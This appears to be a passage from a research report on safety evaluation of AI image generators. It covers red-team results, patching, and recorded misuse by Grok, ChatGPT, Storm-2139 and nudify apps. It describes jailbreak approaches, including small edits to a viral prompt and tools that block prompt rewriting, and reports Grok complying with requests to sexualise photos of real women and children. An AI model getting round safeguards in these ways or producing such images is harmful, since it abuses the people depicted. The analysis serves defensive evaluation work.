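Greater capability can also make a model safer. In standard mode, 22.0% of the images that Images 2.0 generated from OpenAI's adversarial prompts broke the rules before filtering. The figure was 6.7% in thinking mode, which turns unsafe requests into safe ones. The filters then caught 96.1% of the violations in standard mode and 87.5% in thinking mode, so in both modes just under 1% of images broke the rules and got past the filters.

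Watson's claim might still hold for models released after those in the RISE paper. Two of these, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst and Flare, came out on 8 September (Willison, 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*), and the RISE paper has no results for either.

### Repeating a test on each version

OpenAI ran the same set of adversarial prompts on Images 2.0 and both 2.5 models. This table gives the percentage of prompts that led to an unsafe image the safeguards would have missed.

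| Content | Images 2.0 (%) | 2.5 Sunburst (%) | 2.5 Flare (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 1.64 | 1.09 | 1.41 |
| Sexual | 2.07 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| Violence and gore | 1.93 | 0.64 | 1.93 |
| Hate | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Wrongdoing | 2.45 | 2.86 | 3.27 |

None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which suits a repeated prompt set because it uses only prompts whose outcome changed between versions. Very few outcomes changed. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with four unsafe images from 193 prompts on Images 2.0, one on Sunburst and two on Flare. A fall from four to one could easily be due to chance, so the test could miss a real improvement or a modest decline in safety.

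The results don't support the idea that the 2.5 models are easier to break, but they don't rule it out. OpenAI wrote the prompts in advance and didn't adapt them to the new models. A search like RISE could find weaknesses in Flare that a fixed set of prompts would miss. The labels also came from an automated system, which OpenAI acknowledges may make mistakes.

Comparing versions of a model can be misleading unless each is tested with the same prompts and grading. In April, OpenAI reported that 27 of 3,112 images (0.9%) from Images 2.0 in standard mode were unsafe and undetected. In September, the figure for Images 2.0 was 1.64%, so the prompts, the grading or the safeguards must have changed in between. Comparing April's 0.9% with Sunburst's 1.09% would suggest that the newer model was slightly worse, but the direct comparison in September suggested it was better.

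Old versions also disappear, which makes it hard for outsiders to repeat a test over several years. OpenAI removed DALL·E 3 from its API in May 2026, so nobody can run a new attack on it there for comparison. Researchers therefore need to keep the original images as well as the scores to apply a new judge to old results.

### What a patch removes

A company can block a published prompt within days, or sooner if it only has to add the text to a blocklist. It can also train a classifier on the prompt, which should catch close variants too. Neither step necessarily stops someone from expressing the same idea in a new way.

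In mid-2026, Mindgard, a British company that specialises in finding ways around AI safeguards, got ChatGPT to produce violent and sexualised images. According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), the method needed only small changes to a prompt template that was already widely known.

bdnews24 (2026) reports that the researchers alerted OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. They believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got around the block. OpenAI took further action after the BBC contacted it. According to InternetUA, the researchers told reporters that they had found other ways around the new restrictions too.

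This is evidence that the first fixes were too narrow, although it comes mainly from the people who found the weakness. Without success rates from before and after each change, readers can't tell whether the fixes made the attack much harder or hardly affected it. An attacker who needed two tries before a patch and 50 after it can still truthfully report getting around the patch.

Attacks that depend on a fixed set of seed prompts are probably the easiest to patch. Kharlapenko and colleagues write that companies have often blocked human-written seeds that used to work, but give no dates or rates. When they replaced RPG-RT's seeds with simpler ones, some more explicit than the originals and some less, the attack had no successes. Their version of JANUS, which also starts from seeds, got past the lenient filter on FLUX.2 but failed against both the strict filter and DALL·E 3 with each of three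 sets of 40 seeds.

RISE's strategies may last longer because each can produce many different prompts. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that strategies often worked for new scenes and could be used to start a search on another service. They did not publish a test of how long the strategies keep working. They also committed to coordinating with the affected companies before publication, so the services may have changed by the time anyone reads the results.

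To test whether an attack keeps working over time, researchers could send a service three sets of prompts every week: the originals, close rewordings, and new prompts based on the same strategy. If only the originals stop working, the company has probably blocked their exact text. If the rewordings also fail but the new prompts still work, the filter recognises the old examples but doesn't cover the strategy behind them. A fall in the success rates of all three sets would suggest a broader fix. The researchers should also send harmless requests, because if the service starts refusing those too, it has become stricter in general.

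Each test also reveals its prompts to the company, which could then block them. Researchers can check for this by keeping some prompts unused until later rounds. If the unused prompts work much better than those sent every week, the repeated testing has probably caused part of the decline.

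## Comparing laboratory attacks with recorded misuse

An attack may keep working for years without anyone outside a laboratory using it. One way to check a threat model is to compare it with recorded cases, looking at what access people had, how much skill they needed, how they got the images and how many they made. The evidence for these cases varies in quality, from a lawsuit based on server records to news reports about a deleted forum thread.

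Most of the laboratory attacks described so far start from text alone, while most recorded misuse starts from an uploaded photograph. With text alone, the model must have learned the person's appearance in training, so an attacker can target a film star but would struggle to target a classmate. An uploaded photograph can supply anyone's face, and the written request can be a few ordinary words. A success rate for text prompts is therefore weak evidence of how easily an attacker could get the same service to alter a photograph.

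### Prompts traded on a forum

*Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) summarises a WIRED report on people who used Gemini and ChatGPT to turn pictures of clothed women into bikini deepfakes, often without the women's consent. Users exchanged prompts and techniques in a Reddit thread that is no longer available. The U.S. Senate's *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026) describes an exchange in which one user wanted a woman to appear to be wearing a bikini and another promptly made and shared the picture. (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate imagery.) The platform later removed the community where this exchange took place, which was devoted to evading AI safeguards.

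These people needed only consumer accounts and a prompt that someone else had already tested. The person who wanted the picture needed neither, because another member made it. A threat model limited to one attacker working alone would not cover this arrangement.

Nobody has published a count of the pictures or the failed attempts, and the later accounts rely on WIRED's reporting. The case is good evidence that people share working prompts, but it doesn't show how often the prompts worked.

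It also shows a limit of strict laboratory measures. RISE's success rates for nudity count only explicit violations, so a picture of a woman in a bikini would probably count as a failed attack, even though it could be serious abuse of the woman in the photograph.

### Where the three million Grok images come from

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an account on the social network X that answers users' posts. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. Interest surged after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

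The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, produced the widely repeated estimate of three million sexualised Grok images. It took a random sample of 20,000 Grok images from 29 December to 8 January and, with the help of AI, classified 12,995 as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the calculation, which applies that share to about 4.6 million images to get 3,002,712.

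With such a large sample, chance alone would shift the total by only about 30,000 either way, so the definition matters far more. The nonprofit counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual, so an ordinary beach picture could qualify. The New York Times made a more cautious estimate from 525,000 images, using two AI models and checking a selection by hand. It found that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. As Conger and colleagues describe them, neither method separated edited photographs of real people from pictures of invented ones or checked for consent.

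The estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it rests on only 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This treats the estimate as a minimum and assumes that every sexualised image of a child counts as child sexual abuse imagery. Even so, the 101 images alone are evidence of a grave failure.

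Most of these images apparently required no jailbreak, since users made plain requests and Grok carried them out. It is less clear whether X had a safeguard against those requests. According to Digital Camera World, Grok had complied with similar requests in May 2025 and started refusing them after an investigative report. TechSpot reports that xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content in August. At the end of the year, X added a button for editing any photograph. Either Grok had stopped refusing such requests by then, or the refusals never covered the new feature. X's stated policy was zero tolerance for non-consensual nudity, but users would have needed a jailbreak only if a filter enforced it.

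On 8 January, X limited image generation on its platform to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. A week later, it barred users from asking Grok's X account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly did not respond to requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website continued to make sexual images in private.

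In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported, again from WIRED's work, that dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still available on Grok's website. Guides to bypassing the restrictions were also circulating publicly. In the first week of January, a plain request had been enough, so few people would have needed a guide.

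### A small change to a viral prompt

The viral prompt behind Mindgard's attack on ChatGPT began as a way to get funny pictures. According to a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline, Mindgard's version didn't specify what the pictures should show. A prompt filter therefore had no forbidden scene to recognise, and blocking the images depended mainly on the output filter. OpenAI added safeguards against such prompts, but Mindgard says further variations still worked.

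Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* reports that the same prompt and variations of it also worked on Grok, so the attack transferred between two companies' products without any optimisation. Mindgard found this on 11 June, told xAI the next day, received an automated response and published in July.

When journalists tried the prompt for Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard said repeated attempts can eventually succeed and supplied a video of the attack working. SpaceXAI, which now runs Grok, did not respond to Axios. None of these accounts gives a success rate, so it is unclear how reliably the attack works. Mindgard sells red-teaming and benefits from publicity about weaknesses, although the BBC did see some of the ChatGPT images.

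It took a professional to find the change, but others could reuse it simply by copying and pasting. The case shows that a jailbreak existed, but not that anyone misused it. However, the original prompt was so popular that other people may well have made a similar change, on purpose or by accident.

Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes a separate problem from earlier in the year, which let users generate sexualised images of real and fictitious people. Mindgard discovered it on 1 January and disclosed it to OpenAI on 28 January. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but in June Mindgard showed the BBC a new image made by a different method. This attack put real people's faces into generated pictures, so it is closer to photo editing than the viral prompt is.

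### Stolen keys and shared tools

The best-documented case of organised misuse dates from July 2024, when Microsoft discovered that someone was making forbidden images with stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. The keys gave access to DALL·E through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which accepted only approved customers. Microsoft named the network responsible Storm-2139 and sued in December.

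Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the tools, providers adapted them and supplied them to others, often for payment, and users made the images. Many of the images were sexual pictures of celebrities, which fits the method, because the tools generated images from text alone.

According to Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025), the software had a simple interface so that less skilled people didn't have to write code. It was also meant to stop the service from rewriting prompts, and it reported refusals. Users did much of the work by hand. Microsoft says they revised blocked prompts, shared techniques that got past the filters and entered thousands of malicious prompts. Its examples are changes in wording and notation that a person could think of without an algorithm.

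The network had much of what an automated search requires: programmers, a way to send requests automatically, a record of refusals and access that someone else paid for. SneakyPrompt had been published the year before, yet Microsoft describes people revising prompts by hand. This is only one case, but it supports the view of Apruzzese and colleagues that even capable attackers choose simple methods when those work.

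If an attacker is using a stolen key and Microsoft closes the account, the legitimate customer loses access and the attacker moves on to another stolen key. Microsoft revoked the first key it found, but more soon appeared on a message board. Azure normally emails the customer after confirming abuse, so in this case the warning would presumably have gone to the victim of the theft.

Microsoft alleges that the network made thousands of harmful images. The number of people involved is unclear. The complaint lists seven users, three of whom apparently made nothing forbidden, while an anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyer mentioned a proxy with more than 3,500 users, a figure nobody has verified. Although the complaint contains only allegations, it is better evidence about the method than any of the news reports, because Microsoft had access to prompts and images, and hidden labels in many of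 the images helped the company trace them to its own service.

The table compares the four cases.

| Case | Starting point | Access | Skill | Method | Scale | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and ChatGPT forum, December 2025 | Uploaded photographs | Consumer accounts | Little | Shared prompts | Unknown | Journalists' account of a deleted thread |
| Grok on X, December 2025 to January 2026 | Largely uploaded photographs | X accounts, later paid ones | None | Plain requests | 1.8 to 3 million sexualised images (estimates) | Public posts, sampled and classified mainly by AI |
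| Mindgard, May to July 2026 | Text | ChatGPT and Grok | Professional to find, little to reuse | Small change to a viral prompt | No recorded misuse | The company's tests, partly seen by journalists |
| Storm-2139, 2024 | Text | Stolen API keys | High for the toolmakers, little for users | Custom software and manual rewording | Thousands of images (alleged) | Company records described in a lawsuit |

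None of them involved gradients or an automated search, as far as the published accounts show.

### Open models and nudify apps

Someone who wants to undress a person in a photograph can do so without a major company's product. Hugging Face, a site for sharing open-weight models, hosts free demonstrations called Spaces that run in a web browser. In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested the models behind the site's most prominent image editors. When they uploaded an AI-generated picture of a person and made one plain request for nudity, seven of the nine models produced it.

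The researchers tried no adversarial techniques, so this was not a test of jailbreaks. One request per model is too few to estimate a success rate, but enough to show that the capability is easy to find. They also used a language model to check the source code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. About 3% filtered their output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture.

Bouchaud and Semenzin studied what people ask image editors to do by setting up editors that recorded requests but returned only an error message. In a week, they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A vision-language model classified 73% as sexual, and the researchers checked a subset of its labels by hand. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or sexualise someone in the uploaded picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor.

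The researchers consider 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised the editors for sexual use, but it may not be one. They kept no user identifiers, so a few persistent people could have sent many different requests, especially after getting an error. Someone who wanted to remove a background may have gone elsewhere. The test is still unusually direct evidence of what people try to do when they think nobody is checking.

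Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without consent. The company had earlier told Transformer, in response to questions for *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, that its team was always working to identify content that broke its guidelines. Two days after the AI Forensics report, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) sent a letter asking how the company had reviewed such tools before they became public. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically finds Spaces that can digitally undress people, which suggests the company could search for them too.

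Nudify services, which sell this capability as a finished product, are even easier to use. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 such websites. An image cost $0.64 on average, and the customer only had to upload a photograph. None of the sites checked whether the person shown had consented. Indicator, a publication that tracks these services, counted more than 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025.

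Similar tools are available in ordinary app stores. For *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), the Tech Transparency Project created four accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy, two with Apple and two with Google. It searched for 14 terms and tested the first 15 apps for each on AI-generated photographs of women. It found 135 apps that could digitally undress someone or put them into sexual images or videos. The accounts could download dozens of these apps with or without parental controls.

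The report puts the apps' combined downloads at 5.5 billion and their revenue at $3.9 billion. These figures don't measure misuse, because the search terms included "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", and the totals probably include many downloads by people who wanted a general editing app for harmless reasons. Google said it had suspended apps that broke its rules, and Apple tightened its guidelines three days after the researchers contacted it. Apps that the companies removed from their stores kept working on the test phones.

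### Do easy alternatives make jailbreaks matter less?

If attackers choose the easiest method that works, few people who want a fake nude image of an acquaintance will spend an evening trying to get past ChatGPT's filters when a nudify site can produce one for less than a dollar. Blocking a jailbreak may then only send the attacker to another service. If a company prevents *N* forbidden images and people make a share *s* of them elsewhere, the total number of such images falls by only *N*(1 − *s*).

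Nobody has measured *s*, but there are signs that some people switch. In *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, an investigation for the research firm Graphika, Patane found X users asking Grok which app had made a sexualised picture or which was best for making one. Grok named nudify services and linked to them. Patane acknowledges that some of those users may have been advertising the services.

The Grok case is also the best evidence for the opposite view. Nudify sites were already cheap and popular in December 2025, yet the number of images from Grok rose fourteenfold in days. Imran Ahmed, who heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, argues that earlier tools never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. Many of those who joined in had presumably never looked for a nudify site, and a refusal might well have stopped them.

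The fall in images after X began charging is consistent with this, since it suggests that even a small obstacle deters casual users. But the count covers only Grok's public posts, and some people may have moved to the private app. Data on visits to nudify sites in the weeks after X's restrictions could help show whether users switched to those sites or mostly stopped.

Whether an alternative is useful also depends on the content someone wants. A nudify app doesn't help someone who wants a fake news photograph or an accurate diagram of something dangerous, but a good enough open-weight model may. The members of Storm-2139 could have run Stable Diffusion on their own computers in 2024, with no filter and no risk of a lawsuit, but they went to considerable trouble to use DALL·E. They may have wanted better pictures or preferred a service that someone else was paying for.

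The alternatives may also become harder to use. An EU ban on nudification tools took effect in December 2026. Bouchaud and Semenzin describe it as covering systems designed to make non-consensual sexual images and those without reasonable safeguards against them. If governments and app stores close such services, some of their customers will probably try the major products instead, and jailbreaks of those products will become more valuable.

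On balance, the argument from alternatives is strong for a determined person who wants to make a fake nude of someone in private, but much weaker for casual users of a popular product and for images that the alternatives make badly.

### Misuse that leaves no public trace

Recorded cases are a biased sample of misuse because they include only the cases somebody noticed. People noticed the Grok images because Grok posted them publicly, and the Reddit thread because anyone could read it. A skilled person who blackmails someone with one convincing picture has good reason to keep it secret, and the victim may too.

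Suppose 1,000 people misuse a generator with crude methods and 50 with sophisticated ones. If 10% of the crude cases become public but only 1% of the sophisticated ones, the public record will contain about 100 crude cases and probably no sophisticated ones. A reader would conclude that skilled misuse doesn't happen, although it makes up almost 5% of cases.

The same bias affects who appears to be a victim, because sexual deepfakes tend to become news when they show celebrities. Only 3.6% of the requests that Bouchaud and Semenzin recorded involved a recognisable person. The image-editing tools in that study worked from uploaded photographs, so users could target anyone. Storm-2139's text-only tools would have been of little use against a private individual, which may be another reason its known images feature celebrities.

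Outsiders saw only part of the problem, even on X. Indicator notes that people also used the standalone Grok app, where images are private, and that the Internet Watch Foundation linked the app to sexual images of children aged 11 to 13. Telegram users also exchanged tips. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X*, for the research group AlgorithmWatch, that the problem on X went well beyond Grok and that X blocked the group's attempt to study it.

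Another problem with incident databases is that they can mix misuse with research. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, which relies on press articles, has an entry headed *Researchers Bypass AI Image Generator Safeguards to Create NSFW Content* (2023), which describes a laboratory attack by Johns Hopkins University researchers on DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion. Its entry on the AI Forensics study, *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), concerns tools that needed no jailbreak. Anyone who counted both as attacks on safeguards would learn little about what abusers do.

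Records of misuse contain no optimisation attacks, but this is only moderate evidence that nobody uses them. Gibberish stands out in a company's logs, so Microsoft's analysts would probably have noticed it among Storm-2139's prompts. They would have had more trouble recognising the readable prompts that newer automated searches produce.

Better evidence would have to come from sources that don't depend on publicity. The companies could publish how often suspended accounts showed signs of automation, such as hundreds of slightly different requests in an hour, and whether those accounts were used to edit photographs or to generate images from text. Decoy services like those of Bouchaud and Semenzin can show what people want from an unguarded tool, but not what they would do after a refusal.

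## Weighing cheap and expensive attacks in a safety evaluation

Nobody has good data on how many people use each kind of attack. An evaluator comparing two image generators therefore has to decide how much weight to give each kind, and that decision can change which generator looks safer.

### Three ways to rank two systems

Suppose plain-language attacks succeed in 2% of tries on service A and 0.2% on service B, while an automated search succeeds in 10% of tries on A and 25% on B. A is then weaker than B against ordinary users but stronger against people with the right software.

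One option is to rank systems by their worst result, which is 10% for A and 25% for B, so A comes out safer. The rule is simple, and a company can't hide a serious weakness in an average. But it ignores how many people can carry out the attack, and it penalises whichever system the testers worked on hardest. The worst result also tends to be too high by chance. If testers try 20 attacks that each truly succeed 3% of the time, using 100 prompts per attack, the highest rate they measure will average about 6.5%. They can correct for this by running the worst attack again on new prompts.

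Another option is to rank systems by the cheapest attack that works. Suppose a try by hand costs $1 in labour and five cents for the image, and the search costs $500 to set up. The first unsafe image then costs about $53 by hand on A, and about $525 by hand or $500 with the search on B, so B ranks as safer. This rule fits the view that attackers choose the easiest method, but it ignores everything after the first image and depends on what counts as a working attack.

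In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report for the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) apply a version of this rule to text models. They combined 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and counted a combination as working if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Finding a working combination at random cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A thousand random combinations included none that worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the report gives only a minimum cost for those models. A 75% threshold would be far too high for image generators, where one success may be all an attacker wants. It would exclude RISE, which has a 13% success rate on DALL·E 3.

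The remaining option is to estimate the total harm:

*H* = Σᵢ *N*ᵢ *t*ᵢ *p*ᵢ *s*ᵢ

For each type of attacker *i*, *N* is the number of attackers, *t* is the number of tries each makes, *p* is the success rate per try, and *s* is the severity of each unsafe image. The table assumes 100,000 casual users who make five tries each and skilled attackers who make 4,000 each. Every image has a severity of 1, so the totals are numbers of unsafe images.

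| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Casual users, 500,000 tries | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 skilled attackers, 200,000 tries | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| **Total with 50 skilled attackers** | **30,000** | **51,000** |
| 5 skilled attackers, 20,000 tries | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| **Total with 5 skilled attackers** | **12,000** | **6,000** |

A is safer if there are 50 skilled attackers, and B is safer if there are five.

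### When the weights are uncertain

The ranking changes at 15 skilled attackers, because casual users get 9,000 more images from A than from B, while each skilled attacker gets 600 more from B (9,000 / 600 = 15). An evaluator who can't tell whether there are five skilled attackers or 50 can't say which system is safer, and needs better information about attackers rather than more precise success rates from extra test prompts.

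Considering only the most likely number of skilled attackers can also mislead. If there is an 80% chance of five and a 20% chance of 50, the average is 14, and the expected totals are almost equal, at 15,600 images for A and 15,000 for B. The 20% chance of 50 skilled attackers nearly cancels out B's advantage in the more likely case.

Severity affects the comparison in the same way as the number of attackers. If skilled attackers' images are three times as harmful as casual users' images, five skilled attackers count as much as 15 casual users, and the two systems tie.

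The comparison also depends on whether harm is measured by the number of images or the number of successful attackers. Someone who wants one fake photograph to humiliate a classmate may stop after getting it. The chance of at least one success in five tries is 9.6% on A and 1.0% on B, so about 9,600 casual users would succeed on A and 1,000 on B. All the skilled attackers would almost certainly succeed on both. By the second measure, B is much safer even with 50 skilled attackers.

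A company can also change some of these numbers. If B closed accounts quickly enough to cut each skilled attacker's tries from 4,000 to 400, fifty skilled attackers would do no more damage than five do in the table. That would make B the safer system without any improvement in its filters.

Some schemes fix in advance how much each kind of test counts. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) adds up the hours that experts spend attacking a model, counting an hour with full access to its weights as 1 and an hour through an ordinary public interface as 0.2. It calls these values illustrative placeholders. They may suit its purpose of estimating how much remains unknown about a model, but an evaluator who used them to rank image generators would count the tests that most resemble recorded misuse the least.

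It is better to publish the success rates separately, along with the point at which the ranking changes. Readers who think there are 100 skilled attackers can then reach their own conclusion. If one system does better under every plausible assumption, the weights don't affect the ranking.

### The case for testing cheap attacks first

Far more people can type a sentence than run a search program. The flood of Grok images in January 2026 shows how quickly a very easy method can spread, although most of the people who made them needed no jailbreak.

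Timm and colleagues argue that if a low-cost automated test can find a weakness, the developer can usually patch it easily. They therefore treat resistance to common attacks as a minimum standard, but warn that a model that meets it may still be insecure.

Their results give some support to starting with simple tests. They compared random combinations of techniques with 500 combinations guided by experts. For Grok and Gemini, the two approaches produced similar rankings of which fields were weakest, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would be perfect agreement). But random testing greatly underestimated how weak those fields were. On Grok, 6% of the random combinations passed the 75% threshold, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. Some of the agreement in rankings also comes from the study's design, since both approaches used the same collection of techniques and neither adapted to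 the model's answers.

Results from image generators are less reassuring. RISE got nudity past DALL·E 3, although three older attacks failed when Kharlapenko and colleagues reran them on it. The failure of a weak attack is little evidence that a stronger one will fail, and someone who had seen only the older attacks might have wrongly declared the model secure against nudity.

Casual misuse can harm many people even if most of it is mild, because the group of casual attackers is very large. Someone who makes five half-hearted tries may be curious and delete the result, but a bikini picture of a colleague may take only one try. Low-effort attacks can also be scaled up. Mustafa and colleagues point out that a simple language model could generate endless variations on a plain-language attack, which would let an unskilled person make thousands of tries.

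### The case for strong attacks

People who want to do the most damage are probably more willing to spend time and money. An extortionist or a propaganda group has a reason to keep trying after a casual user would give up, so an evaluation that counts all attackers equally could understate the risk from the most harmful ones.

Strong attacks can also become cheaper quickly. RISE's fixed cost on a commercial service is already only a few hundred dollars by the earlier estimates. A company that dismisses automated search as too expensive may have to reconsider before it releases its next model.

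Skilled attackers' discoveries can also spread to casual users. Suppose a strategy found by the search leaks, and casual users who obtain it succeed as often as the search does. Even with only five skilled attackers, B would become the more dangerous system once about 7% of casual users had the strategy. At that point, each system would produce roughly 15,000 unsafe images.

Sharing a strategy has a drawback for attackers, because the more people use it, the sooner the company is likely to notice. But Mindgard's experience with ChatGPT suggests that a first patch can be too narrow. A leaked strategy could do considerable damage in the days or weeks before a broader fix.

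Another reply is that determined attackers can use an open-weight model or a nudify app instead. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that red-team reports rarely measure what people could do with conventional tools, so they can't show how much harm a system adds. The added harm is probably greatest for pictures that the alternatives make badly.

On balance, evaluators should start with attacks that take few resources, because failing these is enough to show that the system needs work. A system that passes still needs a strong test, especially if the evaluators will later report that it is safe.

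### When severity should override frequency

The formula for total harm assumes that enough mild images are as bad as one terrible image. This assumption is reasonable for comparing similar kinds of content, such as two grades of gore, but it makes little sense for an accurate diagram that helps someone make a biological weapon, because no reduction in bikini pictures would compensate for that diagram.

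Severity should override frequency when one image can do grave harm that the company cannot undo. For such content, the company should set a maximum attack success rate and fail any system that exceeds it, regardless of its total score.

OpenAI took this approach to biological risk. After an expert found that a few infographics could help a novice, OpenAI set its safeguards for Images 2.0 as if the model had reached the company's "high" level of biological capability, without first estimating how many people would ask for such pictures. It tested its monitor on 772 images in this category and reports, without giving figures, that the monitor's precision and recall were comparable to those of its text systems.

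Verifying a maximum success rate can take many tests. If 3,000 independent tests produce no success, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. But at 0.1%, an attacker who makes 4,000 tries would still get about four images. To keep that attacker's chance of at least one success below 5%, the rate would have to be below about 0.0013%, and showing this with the same confidence would take roughly 234,000 tests with no success.

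Limiting the number of tries is more practical. If the company closed an account after ten attempts to generate severe content and the attacker couldn't open another, a success rate of 0.5% would be low enough, and about 600 tests without a successful attack would demonstrate it. An evaluation for the worst content therefore has to cover account closures and monitoring as well as filters.

The company should publish its list of severe categories before testing. Otherwise it could choose which categories count as severe to make its results look better. The list should also be short, because a long one would encourage filters that block many harmless pictures.

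### Legal limits on testing

Sexual images of children belong on any list of severe content, but most testers cannot lawfully try to produce them. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet confirms that it is illegal there to create, possess or distribute such images, even if an AI system made them. A tester whose attack succeeded could be committing a crime, with narrow exceptions for work such as criminal investigations.

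The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* may provide a way round this. It lets the government create a legal defence for authorised people who test whether a technology can produce prohibited material. The government can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees and make a breach of the conditions punishable by a fine. This power came into force on 29 June 2026, but it doesn't protect a tester until the government makes regulations and then authorises that tester.

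The defence could cover more than child abuse imagery, because the Act's list of offences also includes possessing extreme pornography and creating fake intimate images of adults. Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, had announced this wider scope in his *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*. The scope matters to testers of editing tools because digitally undressing a real person in a photograph without consent can be an offence, even for research. AI Forensics avoided that problem by uploading an image of an AI-generated person.

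The Act also makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a tool made or adapted to generate child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The published text lists this offence as not yet in force. According to the factsheet, it targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose, not AI developers in general. The Internet Watch Foundation found one web page that linked to optimised models featuring 128 named victims.

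An unauthorised evaluator should report this category as "not tested directly" instead of recording zero successes. With legal advice, a company may be able to switch off image generation and check whether its prompt filter refuses the requests. An authorised body would still have to test the output filter. OpenAI mentions multiple evaluations for high-risk categories involving minors, but its system card gives no results for them. The law differs between countries, so a company with testers in several of them needs to check the law in each one.

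### Which attackers does OpenAI's test represent?

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 gives unusually detailed results for the product's filters. The company wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images, generated the images and checked whether each layer of filtering would have caught the violations. In thinking mode, it ran the prompts more than once because the first run produced so few violations.

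| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules before filtering | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations the image layer caught | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Violations the prompt layer caught | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Violations only the prompt layer caught | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Violations neither layer caught | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

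OpenAI's headline result is that 99.1% of outputs were safe in standard mode and 99.2% in thinking mode, but most of the images would have been safe without any filter. The 3.9% and 12.5% in the last row are more informative about what happens when an attacker gets the model to draw something forbidden.

The undetected share of all images is almost the same in standard mode (0.87%) and thinking mode (0.84%). But an attacker who could get the model to produce a forbidden picture every time would get more of them past the filters in thinking mode, if the filters missed the same share in each mode as they did with OpenAI's pictures. They may miss a different share, because the attacker's pictures could be easier or harder to recognise.

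The prompts were fixed, so the test best represents someone who makes one deliberate attempt and doesn't learn from a refusal, perhaps a casual user or a hobbyist pasting in a prompt. A persistent person would have better odds. At 0.87% per try, the chance of at least one success is about 4% in five independent tries and 35% in 50.

The test is much less informative about automated search. The two layers largely missed different violations. If their errors in standard mode had been independent, both would have missed about 20 of the same images, close to the actual 27. A program that learns from results could look for prompts that both layers miss. RISE's rate of 3.27% of prompts on GPT-Image-2, the corresponding model in OpenAI's API, is equivalent to between 1.1% and 3.3% of images. The content and judges differed, so comparing this with 0.87% gives only a rough indication that searching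 helps.

OpenAI used an automated grader that assessed each image ten times and took the consensus. Repetition reduces random errors, but if the grader consistently misclassifies a type of image, the ten assessments will probably repeat the mistake. The card doesn't report a check against human labels, results by category, or what share of harmless requests the filters blocked.

OpenAI says the percentages don't represent ordinary use, and converting them into a number of unsafe images requires an estimate of hostile traffic. If one in 10,000 of the company's 4 billion weekly images came from a request like the test prompts and the 0.87% rate held, about 3,500 unsafe images would get through each week. With one hostile request in a million, the number would be about 35.

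### Official guidance on safeguards

In February 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, published *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance that sets out five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

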